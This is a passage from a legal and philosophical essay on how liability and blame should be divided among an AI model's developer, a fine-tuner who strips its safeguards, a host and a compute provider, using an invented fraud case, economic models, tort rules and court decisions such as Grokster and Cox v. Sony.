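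The fine-tuner gives up $50,000 in donations by not uploading the stripped model. The but-for comparison put the fine-tuner's contribution at $80 million, but it assumed nobody else would supply a stripped copy. If the criminals need three months to find an equally good one, withholding the model prevents a quarter of that amount, or $20 million.

| Party | Annual cost ($ million) | Harm avoided ($ million) | Cost per dollar of harm avoided | Net saving ($ million) |
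|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 12 | 40 | $0.30 | 28 |
| Fine-tuner | 0.05 | 20 | $0.0025 | 19.95 |
| Host | 3 | 25 | $0.12 | 22 |
| Compute provider | 8 | 10 | $0.80 | 2 |

The fine-tuner can prevent harm at by far the lowest cost, a quarter of a cent per dollar of harm avoided. Its cost would still be the lowest even if the stripped model had many lawful users, because their losses and the fine-tuner's would have to total $2.4 million a year before restraint cost as much per dollar as the host's screening. But the low cost only helps a deterrer if the fine-tuner would respond to a threat, and an anonymous uploader may not.

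Cost per dollar of harm prevented also doesn't show how much harm a precaution prevents in total. The developer's measures cost far more than the fine-tuner's restraint, but they save $28 million after expenses, while the fine-tuner's restraint saves just under $20 million. In Calabresi's thought experiment, a person who could bribe only one party would choose the developer. Someone who could bribe several would start with the fine-tuner, because that bribe is so cheap, and then work out what the others could add.

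That cannot be done by adding up the table. The four figures for harm avoided total $95 million, but some of the precautions would prevent the same crimes. Suppose $15 million of the harm the host could prevent would already be avoided if the fine-tuner held back. The host's $3 million would then prevent only $10 million more, and its cost per dollar of harm avoided would rise from 12 cents to 30, the same as the developer's.

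The ranking of the developer and the host also depends on which groups' crimes the deterrer counts. If the developer's precautions also prevented $80 million of harm by other groups, its $12 million would prevent $120 million of harm in total, at a cost of 10 cents per dollar of harm prevented. That would make it cheaper than the host, unless the host's screening stopped other groups too. A prosecutor with one case and a regulator responsible for a whole market could therefore rank the two differently even if they agreed on all the facts.

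## How the other links respond when only one is punished

The savings calculated for the invented case depend on each party taking its precautions while the others change nothing. But a developer might spend less on filtering once it learns that hosts must screen uploads. A deterrer that punishes one party therefore has to predict how the others will respond.

### A safety floor for one firm or both

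*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models this problem as a game between two firms. A regulator first announces a minimum level of safety, or floor, for the base developer, the fine-tuner or both. The developer then builds a model and chooses how safe to make it. The fine-tuner adapts the model for a market such as hospitals and can make it safer. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two firms share the revenue. If either firm quits, both earn nothing.

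In the simplest version, the firms choose only how much to invest in safety:

developer's payoff = s × r × S − a × D²

fine-tuner's payoff = (1 − s) × r × S − b × (S − D)²

D is the level of safety the developer reaches and S is the final level. The product earns r for each unit of final safety, and the developer receives a share s of that revenue. The coefficients a and b set the two firms' costs. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much.

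The fine-tuner moves last, so its choice is solved first. It adds safety until one more unit would cost as much as it earns, which happens when S − D = (1 − s) × r / 2b. This amount is the same however safe the developer made the model. The developer can therefore take this amount as given, and stops at D = s × r / 2a.

Suppose that r, a and b all equal 1 and the firms split the revenue equally. Each firm then adds 0.25, for a final safety level of 0.50. The table compares this with four sets of floors.

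| Floor on developer | Floor on fine-tuner | Developer reaches | Final safety | Developer's payoff | Fine-tuner's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.0225 |
| None | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.297 | 0 |
| 0.30 | None | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.2125 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A floor of 0.45 on the fine-tuner alone makes the product less safe than no floor. If the developer does nothing, the fine-tuner has to supply all 0.45 or leave the market. Staying earns it 0.0225, slightly more than the zero it would earn by leaving. The developer spends nothing on safety and still collects half the revenue, so its payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.225.

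The developer gains from doing nothing when the floor is above 0.375, because half the floor is then more than 0.1875. Floors below 0.375 change nothing. Floors between 0.375 and 0.50 reduce safety, and one just above 0.375 reduces it by about a quarter. A floor of 0.50 or higher guarantees at least as much safety as the firms would have provided without it.

A floor of 0.60 on the fine-tuner alone raises safety, but the developer contributes only about 0.05, just enough to keep the fine-tuner from quitting. The fine-tuner makes no profit, so any unexpected cost would drive it out of the market.

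With floors of 0.30 on the developer and 0.60 on the fine-tuner, the product is just as safe and both firms earn more than they did without regulation. They could not have achieved this by promising each other to do more, because once the developer had reached 0.30, the fine-tuner could earn 0.2125 by adding its usual 0.25, but only 0.21 by keeping its promise. The developer would expect this and invest less in the first place. When the regulator binds both firms, each can rely on the other to meet its floor.

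The example fixes the revenue share at half, whereas Laufer and colleagues let the firms bargain over it after they learn the floors. They prove that for any split that gives both firms something, some floor on the fine-tuner alone still backfires by reducing safety. The range of floors that backfire is narrower if the developer's share is small. At 20 per cent, it runs only from 0.45 to 0.50. In a revised version of the paper, where firms also choose how well the product performs, Laufer and colleagues simulated nearly 50,000 games and found backfiring under each of three standard bargaining rules.

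The result applies only to weak regulation, which Laufer defines in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* as a floor no higher than the level firms would have reached anyway. A regulator might set such a floor by mistake, because it cannot observe what firms would do without the rule. A law that only requires one of the firms to follow current industry practice comes close to doing this. Laufer also cautions that policymakers cannot use the model to choose among liability, audits and taxes.

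### Where the model fits open weights

The model describes firms that sell a product together, which fits closed AI models fairly well. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes developers that keep their weights private, run their customers' fine-tuned versions on their own machines and charge by use. Such a developer earns more when the adapted product sells well, much as if it took a share of the revenue.

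A developer that gives its weights away usually earns nothing from what others build with them. When its share is zero, the formula sets its investment at zero whether or not the fine-tuner faces a floor, so the developer has no effort to withdraw. Yet developers do test and filter models that they release for free, so they must have reasons that the formula leaves out, such as reputation or fear of regulation. A rule that named fine-tuners as the responsible party could weaken those reasons too, but the formula can't show by how much.

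The fine-tuner in the invented case fits the model even worse. In the model, customers pay for safety and the fine-tuner can only add to it, but this fine-tuner removes it for criminals. Laufer and colleagues leave fine-tuning that makes a model less safe to later work. They also assume that the regulator always enforces its floor. An anonymous uploader would ignore the floor, and a developer who knew this would have no reason to rely on the fine-tuner's compliance.

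One party can still cut its precautions when another adds some, even if the two share no revenue. Suppose the developer in the invented case must pay victims 35 cents for every dollar of harm, however careful it is. Its precautions cost $12 million and prevent $40 million of harm, which saves it $14 million, so they are worth taking. Now a regulator orders the host to screen uploads. Screening prevents $25 million of harm, but the developer's precautions already prevented $10 million of that. The precautions now prevent only $30 million of harm beyond what screening prevents, which saves the developer $10.5 million, less than they cost. The developer drops them, and the total harm prevented falls from $40 million to $25 million. Requiring precautions from both would have prevented $55 million.

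*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which only the firms that build on a model pay for accidents, because the model's provider does not fully control what they do with it. Many markets work this way. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), drawing on the economist Steven Shavell's analysis of accident law, explains that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party with nothing to lose has an incentive to do too little. This is a reason not to punish only the cheapest cost avoider.

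### Dividing the bill among wrongdoers

Courts can make more than one party pay in several ways. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a $100,000 injury for which the victim is 1 per cent at fault, a rich defendant 1 per cent and a poor one 98 per cent. Under proportionate liability, each defendant pays in proportion to its fault, so the rich one owes $1,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $99,000 that the defendants owe together from either of them. A defendant that pays more than its share can usually sue the other wrongdoers for the excess, which is called a contribution claim.

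If everyone can pay, each party ends up paying its own share under any of the rules, because those who overpay can recover the excess through contribution claims. The results differ when a party is insolvent or unknown. Some courts and legislatures then redistribute the missing share. Nguyen and colleagues cite a California case in which two solvent defendants were 10 and 40 per cent at fault. The court divided the insolvent defendant's 50 per cent between them in proportion to their fault, rejecting an equal split, so they paid 20 and 80 per cent of the total.

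For the invented case, suppose that a court attributes 90 per cent of the fault to the fine-tuner and the criminals, whom nobody can identify. It finds that the developer and the host were careless, and puts their fault at 8 and 2 per cent. Assume also that both can pay and that the court has power over both. The $100 million would then fall as follows:

| Rule | Developer pays ($ million) | Host pays ($ million) | Victims go without ($ million) |
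|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed shares | 8 | 2 | 90 |
| Fixed shares, missing share redistributed | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Joint and several, developer sued, no contribution | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint and several, with contribution | 80 | 20 | 0 |

Fixed shares give neither party a reason to be careful, because precautions would cost the developer $12 million to avoid owing $8 million, and the host $3 million to avoid owing $2 million. Both would take care if the court redistributed the missing share or allowed contribution, since the developer would then owe $80 million if it took no precautions, and the host $20 million.

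Without contribution, a careless host could hope that victims would sue only the richer developer. This would be risky, because a careful developer would owe nothing and the victims would then sue the host.

None of these rules changes what the fine-tuner does. Even if investigators identified them, a fine-tuner with $30,000 in savings could lose no more than that, and might risk it for $50,000 a year in donations. A rich, identifiable fine-tuner would behave differently, because nobody would risk a bill of tens of millions of dollars for those donations.

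The risk that one party will be unable to pay can also lead the others to avoid it. If the developer had only $30 million, joint and several liability would leave the host to pay the other $70 million, although the court found the host only 2 per cent at fault. A host that foresaw this might refuse even safe models from small developers. It might also verify uploaders' identities so that it could bring contribution claims against them. Verification would discourage fine-tuners who want to strip safeguards anonymously, but it would also burden lawful ones who prefer a pseudonym, and some would take their work elsewhere.

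### When careful parties have to pay as well

The cases so far assume that a careful developer or host owes nothing. Under strict liability, a party pays for harm even if it took every reasonable precaution. A developer with a fixed share of 8 per cent would still take no precautions, because spending $12 million to prevent $40 million of harm would save it only $3.2 million. With a share of 80 per cent, precautions would be worth taking, but the developer would still owe $48 million for the remaining $60 million of harm. Its total costs would be $60 million, more than the $40 million it earns from the model, so it would stop publishing.

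On these numbers, only a share between 30 and about 47 per cent would lead the developer both to take precautions and to keep publishing. A court would be unlikely to set a share in that range. Making the developer pay only for skipped precautions avoids this problem, provided courts can tell a careful developer from a careless one.

Courts will sometimes get this wrong, and mistakes are much more expensive under joint and several liability. Suppose a court finds a careful developer slightly at fault half the time, and no other party at fault can pay. With a fixed share of 8 per cent, the developer should expect to pay $2.4 million. Under joint and several liability, it would have to pay for the whole $60 million of harm that its precautions did not prevent, so it should expect to pay $30 million. That plus the cost of the precautions is again more than the model earns.

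Nguyen and colleagues conclude that jurors are unlikely to make such mistakes on purpose, by inventing a little fault in a rich company so that the victim gets paid when another defendant is insolvent. They asked 199 Americans to divide the fault in two invented accidents involving AI. Some participants then learned about joint and several liability or another rule under which a small change in fault greatly changes who pays, and a calculator showed them the amounts. Only 10 of their 258 judgements then crossed the threshold that changed the outcome, compared with 3 of 131 among people who had learned no such rule.

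That reassurance is limited because the participants never learned which parties could pay, so they did not have to choose between blaming a rich company a little and leaving the victim with nothing. They also decided alone, about accidents in which nobody meant harm.

The experiment also revealed a problem with fixed shares. In 97 of 398 judgements, participants put some of the blame on the AI system. When they learned that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, they had to move that blame, and in 71 cases at least part of it went to the user or the victim instead of the company that deployed the system. Part of this happened because everyone's share grew once the AI was removed. After adjusting for that, Nguyen and colleagues still found such a shift in 26 of 95 cases. Under fixed shares, every point of fault that moves to a user without money reduces both what the victim can collect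 and what the company would save by being careful.

They therefore propose joint and several liability for people and companies that carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible harm. The proposal covers only unintentional acts, so it would not apply to a fine-tuner who set out to help criminals. They also expect developers and deployers to divide the risk by contract, which an open-weight developer can't do with an anonymous downloader.

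### What lawmakers have chosen

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes companies that are liable for the same damage jointly and severally liable. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The rules for contribution claims may vary by country, since the 2022 proposal, as reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*, left them to national law.

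Under a 2026 Colorado law on automated decisions, courts will divide liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, but only for discrimination claims, the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* explains. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* notes that the law creates no joint and several liability beyond what already existed. The law also voids contract terms that would make one party pay for the other's discrimination, so a developer with more bargaining power cannot use a contract to shift its liability to a customer.

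A developer in Colorado is not liable, however, when a deployer uses the system in a way the developer did not intend, advertise or contract for. Cozen O'Connor's *Colorado Replaces Its AI Act with a Narrower Transparency-Focused Law* therefore advises developers to state their intended uses clearly. That is sensible legal advice, but a developer could follow it by rewriting its documentation without changing the model.

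As a compromise, some American states make a defendant owe the full amount only if it bears most of the fault, commonly 51 per cent or more. A developer or host with a small share of the fault would owe only that share, as it would under fixed shares. The victims in the invented case would recover $10 million of their $100 million.

All these rules require someone to establish who was at fault and by how much. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, would base each party's share on how specifically it intended the kind of output that caused the harm and how well it could foresee that harm. Where nobody can separate the contributions, the parties would be jointly and severally liable. He recognises that shares are hard to prove when several companies contribute. One of his suggestions follows the American Superfund law on cleaning up toxic waste, under which a company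 that contributed to the pollution has to prove that it owes less. A similar rule for AI would give developers and hosts a reason to keep records of their tests and screening, because without them they could have to pay for harm somebody else caused.

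## Judging blame when a later wrongdoer made the choice

A court that divides liability by fault must assign each party a share, and the developer's 8 per cent in the invented case was only an assumption. To justify such a share, or to decide whether the developer deserves punishment at all, a court has to judge how much blame a party bears when its contribution led to harm only because others later chose to do wrong.

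### The claim that a free choice relieves earlier contributors

In *Causation in the Law* (1959), the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré described a principle found throughout English and American law. A second person's "free, deliberate and informed" choice that leads to harm normally relieves the earlier contributor of criminal responsibility. This applies only if the second person intended the harm or recklessly risked it, and the two were not working together. Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, calls this the voluntary intervention principle.

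One argument for the principle comes from the philosophy of action. Some philosophers think an act cannot belong to two people, because either one person's will controls it or the other's does. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), a study of causation in the criminal courts, traces the principle to this idea. The lawyer Glanville Williams concluded that only the last free person to act is responsible, along with any accomplices. The House of Lords relied on this reasoning in a case about a man who died after injecting himself with a drug, and held that the supplier had not caused him to inject it because he chose to do so.

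Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, gives another reason to stop at the later wrongdoer. A judge traces an injury back through its causes until the closer ones account for all the responsibility. Anyone further back is then excused because no responsibility is left to assign, not because of distance alone.

Most people seem to reason in a similar way. Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, drew on experimental psychology and found good support for Hart and Honoré's two main principles, which concern abnormal events and free choices. This is evidence about how people pick out causes, but people could share a mistaken habit of judgement.

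In the invented case, the principle would leave only the criminals responsible, unless one of the others was working with them. The fine-tuner's choice relieves the developer, and the criminals' choice relieves the fine-tuner, the host and the compute provider. That result is hard to accept if the fine-tuner stripped the model hoping that criminals would use it.

Courts do not apply the principle consistently either. *Novus Actus and Beyond* discusses a suspect who uses a hostage as a shield and a police officer who fires and kills the hostage. The officer acted freely, and may have been careless enough to owe damages, but the suspect is still responsible for the death.

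*Novus Actus and Beyond* prefers a test from the philosopher Joel Feinberg, under which a later act relieves the earlier person of less responsibility the more it was to be expected. Feinberg also considered how strong a push the later person needed. In one English case, a woman poured acid over a former lover while he slept. He endured months of treatment and asked for euthanasia in Belgium only after doctors had ruled out any improvement. The jury did not find that she had caused his death. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that she had, because only an extreme push could have brought him to that decision.

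People have stripped the safeguards from thousands of open models, so the developer should have expected somebody to do the same to this one, which strengthens the case for blaming it. But the release did not push anyone towards crime, since the criminals were already looking for a tool, and that weakens the case. Bazargan-Forward suspects that giving someone the means to do wrong differs morally from giving them a motive, but does not settle the question.

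### Zimmerman's challenge

In "Intervening Agents and Moral Responsibility" (1985), the philosopher Michael Zimmerman denied that a later person's choice has any special power to reduce an earlier person's blame. He also rejected the assumption that each outcome comes with a fixed amount of blame, so that everyone's share shrinks as more people join in. If two people each set a fire big enough to burn down the same house, for example, each is as much to blame as a lone arsonist would be.

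If Zimmerman is right, the criminals can be fully to blame without making the developer any less to blame. Damages are different, because the payments have to add up to the victims' loss. A court divides that loss by percentage, and a developer could owe 8 per cent of it without being 8 per cent to blame.

Bazargan-Forward compares a later wrongdoer with a natural event. In one case, a worker leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. In the other, the worker forgets to set the parking brake when a gale is forecast, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into the property. If the damage was equally likely and equally easy to prevent in both cases, it is hard to see why the vandal's free choice should make the worker less careless.

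Zimmerman suggested that people believe a later wrongdoer's choice reduces an earlier person's blame because other people's acts are often hard to foresee and control. This does little to excuse a developer that could easily have foreseen the later act.

Foresight doesn't explain every case. Suppose a man poisons a rival's drink, but the dose is too weak to kill. Another enemy happens to pass by and adds more, and the rival dies. The first man foresaw the death and wanted it, but he seems less responsible for it than if his own dose had been enough. This may be because his act was only part of what it took to kill the rival. He would have the same excuse if the extra poison had got into the drink by accident.

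The developer has a partial excuse because most of the $100 million of harm also required someone to strip the safeguards. But the excuse would be just as strong if a fine-tuner had eroded them by accident while training the model on legal documents. The strength of the excuse depends on how much else was needed to cause the harm, whether or not that included a wrongful choice.

### Wanting the harm and risking it

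Blomberg (2023), in *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, argues that a person can be fully to blame for someone else's free choice. In his example, a man wants an enemy dead and knows that the enemy murdered a violent robber's partner. The robber believes the death was an accident. The man tells the robber the truth, expecting an 80 per cent chance that the robber will take revenge, and the robber freely does so.

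Blomberg compares this man with one who shoots the enemy himself, also with an 80 per cent chance of success. Both men intend the death, know what will probably happen, and bring it about in roughly the way they planned. Blomberg concludes that they are equally to blame. The robber is also fully to blame, but that does not reduce the blame of the man who told him.

Some philosophers object that nobody can cause another person's free act. Blomberg replies that this would make it difficult to explain even how asking for directions leads to an answer. A better objection is that other people are unreliable. The robber might have seen a police car outside the enemy's house and gone home, so the man who told him had less control over the death than the man who fired the gun. Blomberg answers that some people are very predictable, and that someone who kills with an elaborate machine is still a murderer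 even if the machine could easily have failed.

The argument applies to a fine-tuner who removes a model's safeguards so that criminals can use it. It would apply to a developer only if the developer wanted the crimes to happen. Blomberg thinks that people who recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's wrong are also to blame, but only partly.

Bazargan-Forward holds that an enabler is accountable for a later person's wrong if the enabler's act made the wrong significantly more likely, the harm would not have occurred without that act, and the enabler was in a position to know both of these things. On this account, if the vandal escapes, the owners of the damaged property can demand compensation from the careless worker.

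The vandal also wrongs the worker, by using the worker's mistake for an end the worker rejects and making the worker answerable for the damage. Bazargan-Forward treats this as a reason to place more of the cost on the vandal than on the worker, other things being equal. A careless developer that compensated the criminals' victims would likewise have a moral complaint against the criminals, as well as any contribution claim in court.

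### Enabling harm and allowing it

Philosophers have traditionally divided harmful conduct into doing harm and allowing it. In "Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm" (2014), Christian Barry, Matthew Lindauer and Gerhard Øverland argued for treating enabling harm as a separate category. They found evidence that people judge enabling differently from both doing and allowing when deciding who should pay compensation.

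In the invented case, the criminals do the harm. The developer enables it by supplying a capable model, and the fine-tuner by removing an obstacle. A host that learns about the stripped model and leaves it up also enables the harm, because each new download comes from its servers, though it might describe itself as a bystander who merely allows it. A compute provider that keeps renting chips to the criminals after a warning enables the harm too.

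Blame also depends on who had a duty to keep the obstacle in place. Someone who tears down a guard rail that the council put beside a cliff is more to blame than someone who never built one. A landowner who removes a rail on their own land may only be withdrawing protection they were free not to provide, unless they had a duty to protect visitors. The fine-tuner in the invented case removed protection that another party had provided. If the developer later released a version without safeguards, its blame would depend partly on whether the law or its own promises required them.

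A host might also argue that deleting the model would have been useless because another host had the same file. Sartorio argues in *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It* that people can be responsible for things they did not cause. Suppose two hosts hold the only copies of a model. Both learn that criminals depend on it, and neither deletes it. Deleting just one copy would not have stopped the criminals, but as with the two fires, it would be strange if that excused both hosts.

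Gardner, a legal philosopher, describes a view of morality in which one part concerns the difference a person makes to what happens and the other concerns not taking part in a wrong that will happen anyway.

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) develops a theory of the second kind, in which people are accountable for what a group does if they intend to play a part in it, even if their own part made no difference. On this view, the crew of one bomber in the 1945 raid on Dresden could not excuse themselves by saying that the city would have burned without them. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) ties complicity to contribution instead. A helper who knew, or should have known, that they were contributing to a wrong can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose. The helper's blame depends partly on how bad the wrong was and how much the help contributed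 to it.

Under Kutz's theory, a fine-tuner who works with the criminals and adapts the model to their targets shares the blame for their crimes, even if many other people could have removed the same model's safeguards. The developer does not take part in the crimes, so it shares no blame for them under this theory. Lepora and Goodin's theory could count the developer as complicit, but it also gives more weight than Kutz's to how easily the criminals could have replaced the developer's model, since an easily replaced contribution makes less difference.

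Kutz's theory seems right about the fine-tuner who joins in the wrongdoing, but it assigns too little blame to everyone else. A company can do great harm by not caring what its customers do, even if it does not intend to take part in any crime.

### Foreseeing misuse and knowing of it

A developer nearly always foresees that someone will misuse its model. Suppose that 1,000 people might use it for crime, and that each has an independent 1 in 200 chance of doing so. The probability that at least one of them will is then over 99 per cent:

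1 − (199/200)^1000 ≈ 0.993

The developer can be almost certain of a crime but unable to name anyone who will commit it.

Bazargan-Forward contrasts the developer with a gun seller who suspects that a particular customer will use a rifle for a crime. The seller may be much less certain than the developer that anything bad will happen, but can refuse that customer without affecting honest ones. The developer can only take precautions that affect everyone or withhold the model from everyone.

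A party that expects some misuse has a duty to take precautions that are reasonable given the total harm it expects. If it learns of a particular misuse, it also has a duty to stop helping with it. Continuing to help would breach that duty and show that the party does not care about the victims.

Bazargan-Forward notes that an enabler usually creates a smaller risk than the wrongdoer, because somebody still has to take up the opportunity. If there is a 30 per cent chance that a criminal will use a model for an attack, and half of such attacks succeed, the developer creates a 15 per cent risk of harm, while a criminal who attacks creates a 50 per cent risk. But when many people could take up the same opportunity, the developer may create more risk in total than any one criminal does.

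Hilbert proposes dividing liability according to intention and foresight, and compares a language model to a die. The maker of a die that can land only one way knows the result of every throw, while the maker of an ordinary die chooses only the odds. Developers likewise choose the odds of a harmful answer, and a fine-tuner who removes the safeguards raises them. Hilbert would grade blame on American criminal law's scale, which runs from purpose down through knowledge and recklessness to negligence.

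He also suggests that adequate warnings could shift responsibility for an open model from its developer to the people who deploy and use it. That makes sense for a hospital, which can read a warning and choose a safer model. But a warning does little to protect fraud victims, who never see it, or to deter criminals, who may choose the model because of it.

### Applying the factors to the four links

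The arguments so far and some everyday judgements about helping suggest seven factors. The table applies them to the invented case as it stands before anyone has warned the host or the compute provider.

| Factor | Developer | Fine-tuner | Host | Compute provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Does not want the crimes | Unknown | Does not want the crimes | Does not want the crimes |
| Knowledge | Expects that someone will misuse the model | Expects misuse, and makes it easier | Could find the model by its label | Knows how much computing the customer uses, but not why |
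| How specific the help is | A general-purpose model | A model that answers harmful requests | A download service for all kinds of models | Chips that can run anything |
| Replaceability | The older model would cause only $10 million of harm | Criminals find another stripped copy in three months | Other sites may have copies | Criminals can use other hardware |
| Ability to withdraw the help | None after release | Can delete the upload | Can delete its own copy | Can cut off access at once |
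| Benefit from the crimes | None directly | Perhaps some donations | Some extra traffic | Rent from the criminals |
| Duty to prevent misuse | Testing, and reasonable precautions before release | Not to remove other people's safeguards | Enforcing its own rules | Acting on warnings |

There is no agreed way to weigh these factors. Intention should probably count the most, since it can make even a minor contributor fully to blame. *Novus Actus and Beyond* argues that it is unfair to blame people for a harm they had no reason to foresee, because they could not have avoided it, but that someone trying to cause the harm already has good reason to stop.

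Benefit is a much weaker guide to blame. The compute provider earns the same rent from a medical laboratory as from the criminals, so the payment does not show that it approved of the crimes. The evidence against the provider would be stronger if it charged criminals more or ignored a warning in order to keep their business.

The fine-tuner's blame depends heavily on facts that only an investigation could establish. An uploader who wants a model that answers every question may have novelists and security researchers in mind, but is still careless if they publish a powerful model without safeguards and don't consider who else will download it. Advertising the model for attacks makes the help more specific and may reveal intent, depending on the wording. Security firms use "offensive" to describe simulated attacks that their clients have paid for, but an advertisement that promises help with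 extorting hospitals has no innocent meaning. Someone who weakened the safeguards by accident is to blame only if they should have checked for this.

How much a report changes the host's position depends on what it contains. A report that a model is "uncensored" adds little if the model is already labelled that way, but evidence that criminals are using it to rob people gives the host knowledge of a particular misuse. The host needs time to check the evidence, because a rival or a prankster could send a false report. If the host confirms the evidence and leaves the model up, it can no longer argue that it knew only of misuse in general.

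A warning affects the compute provider's blame even more. The provider may be blameless before the warning, but afterwards it can cut off the criminals without affecting any honest customer. The criminals may find other chips, but that is a weak excuse, because the provider would still be choosing to supply people it knows to be criminals.

Suppose the developer's staff remove the safeguards from a copy of the model before release and discover that the copy helps criminals far more than older models do. If the company then releases the model without further precautions, it is reckless rather than negligent, because it knows about a serious risk and ignores it.

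This need not reward a developer for not testing, because people can be to blame for their own ignorance. Blomberg uses the example of drunk drivers, who may have no control when they hit someone but are responsible because they chose to drink. A developer that avoids testing so it can plead ignorance is in a similar position.

Blomberg also cites a case from the philosopher Holly Smith in which a doctor neglects to tell a colleague about new evidence that a treatment harms premature babies. The colleague uses the treatment, it harms a baby, and the doctor is to blame. A developer is open to the same criticism if it learns how easily people can turn its model into a criminal tool and tells neither hosts nor inference providers.

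### Releasing weights that anyone can strip

The hardest case is a developer that wants no crimes, has tested its model and knows that anyone can strip the safeguards at almost no cost. An example from Bazargan-Forward gives a good reason to blame this developer. A man who wants to get rid of his gun collection throws the guns from his car as he drives through a high-crime part of town, instead of selling them or disposing of them safely. He does not want anyone to use them, but a criminal predictably picks one up and commits a murder. Bazargan-Forward holds the man accountable even though the murderer chose freely. He even thinks that the murderer has wronged the man, although the man would be hypocritical to complain.

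The developer also puts something dangerous where it knows criminals will find it, and it can't get the copies back. If it knows that its safeguards will not last, they are a weak defence, and it can't call the fine-tuner's choice a surprise. It should then judge the release by the $100 million of harm that the stripped model will cause, rather than the $20 million that the model would cause with its safeguards intact.

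The best reply is that the gun owner had no good reason for what he did. He could easily have got rid of the guns safely, and throwing them from a car helped nobody except criminals. The developer's model has many lawful users, and if the developer knows of no way to make the safeguards last, it can avoid the remaining harm only by withholding the model from all of them. Hilbert adds that open models can help when closed ones refuse on safety grounds. And if knowing that somebody will misuse a product were enough for blame, most useful work would be blameworthy, including publishing chemistry textbooks and selling kitchen knives.

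This reply is persuasive about some releases, but the comparison with knives is limited because a knife maker cannot make one attacker much more dangerous to thousands of people at once. The benefits and losses also fall on different people. A hospital's cheaper medical assistant does not compensate a pensioner who loses her savings to the criminals. A release can therefore be justified overall and still leave the developer with some duty towards the victims. Lepora and Goodin's theory allows for this because it treats complicity as something that other reasons can outweigh. An aid agency may be right to feed refugees in a camp that killers control, even though some of the food will reach the killers.

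The developer should answer for its own decision, given what it knew and could have done. In the invented case, publishing the model was defensible because withholding it would have prevented $90 million of harm but cost lawful users $500 million. Skipping the $12 million of testing, filtering and staged release was not defensible, because those precautions would have prevented $40 million of harm. A developer that skipped them is to blame for that $40 million, but not for the other $50 million.

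If the model were worth only $45 million a year more to lawful users than the next best one, the release itself would be wrong, because it would add $50 million of harm even with every precaution. The calculation is much less convincing when the harm is death. Few people would accept that saving other users enough money could justify publishing a model likely to help somebody kill thousands.

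## How the law treats those who supply the model or tool

If the developer in the invented case skipped its precautions, it may be to blame for $40 million of harm, but victims can collect from it only if a legal rule makes it pay. They could try to show that it took part in the criminals' wrong (secondary liability) or that it committed a wrong of its own, such as negligence or supplying a defective product. Secondary liability has become hard to prove in the United States, where suppliers have lost only the first of four major Supreme Court cases on it since 2005.

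### Taking part in a customer's wrong

Grokster and StreamCast gave away software that let people copy files from one another's computers. Film and music companies sued, and a study they commissioned found that almost 90 per cent of the files on offer were copyrighted. The software companies relied on a 1984 decision about video recorders, under which the seller of a product with substantial lawful uses is not responsible just because some buyers infringe copyright. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the US Supreme Court unanimously held that this rule does not protect a company that distributes a product in order to promote infringement. There was strong evidence that both companies had this purpose. They had courted former users of Napster, a file-sharing service notorious for piracy, neither had tried to develop a filter, and their advertising income grew with the amount of copying. The Court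 added that the lack of a filter would not have been enough by itself to make them liable.

A developer that releases a model with weak safeguards is in much the same legal position as a company that built no filter. Victims would need evidence beyond the weak safeguards that the developer wanted the crimes, such as advertisements aimed at criminals.

In March 2026 the Supreme Court made contributory copyright claims even harder to win, holding in *Cox v. Sony* that the internet provider Cox Communications was not liable for contributing to its customers' music piracy. Music companies had used more than 163,000 infringement notices to argue that Cox knew which customers kept pirating music. They accused Cox of keeping those customers for their subscription fees while disconnecting people who didn't pay. A jury had awarded the companies $1 billion (Harness IP, *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory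 Copyright Liability for ISPs*, 2026).

According to Sterne Kessler's *Supreme Court Reshapes Contributory Copyright Liability in Cox v. Sony Music*, a provider is not liable merely for continuing to serve customers it knows are infringing. The copyright owner must prove that the provider intended its service to be used for infringement, by showing that it either encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. Cox had done neither. All nine justices agreed on the result, but Schmitz's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment, et al* (2026) reports that Justices Sotomayor and Jackson did not join the majority's opinion. According to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026), Sotomayor would have left room for other forms of secondary liability.

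A compute provider is far more blameworthy if it carries on after a warning, yet Cox received thousands of warnings and owed nothing. But the Cox decision covers only copyright, and victims of fraud or hacking would more likely accuse a supplier of aiding and abetting the criminals.

The Court considered that kind of claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). A gunman acting for Islamic State had killed 39 people in an Istanbul nightclub. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter under a statute that makes people liable for knowingly giving substantial assistance to a terrorist attack. They said the companies did too little to remove the group despite knowing that it recruited and raised money on their sites.

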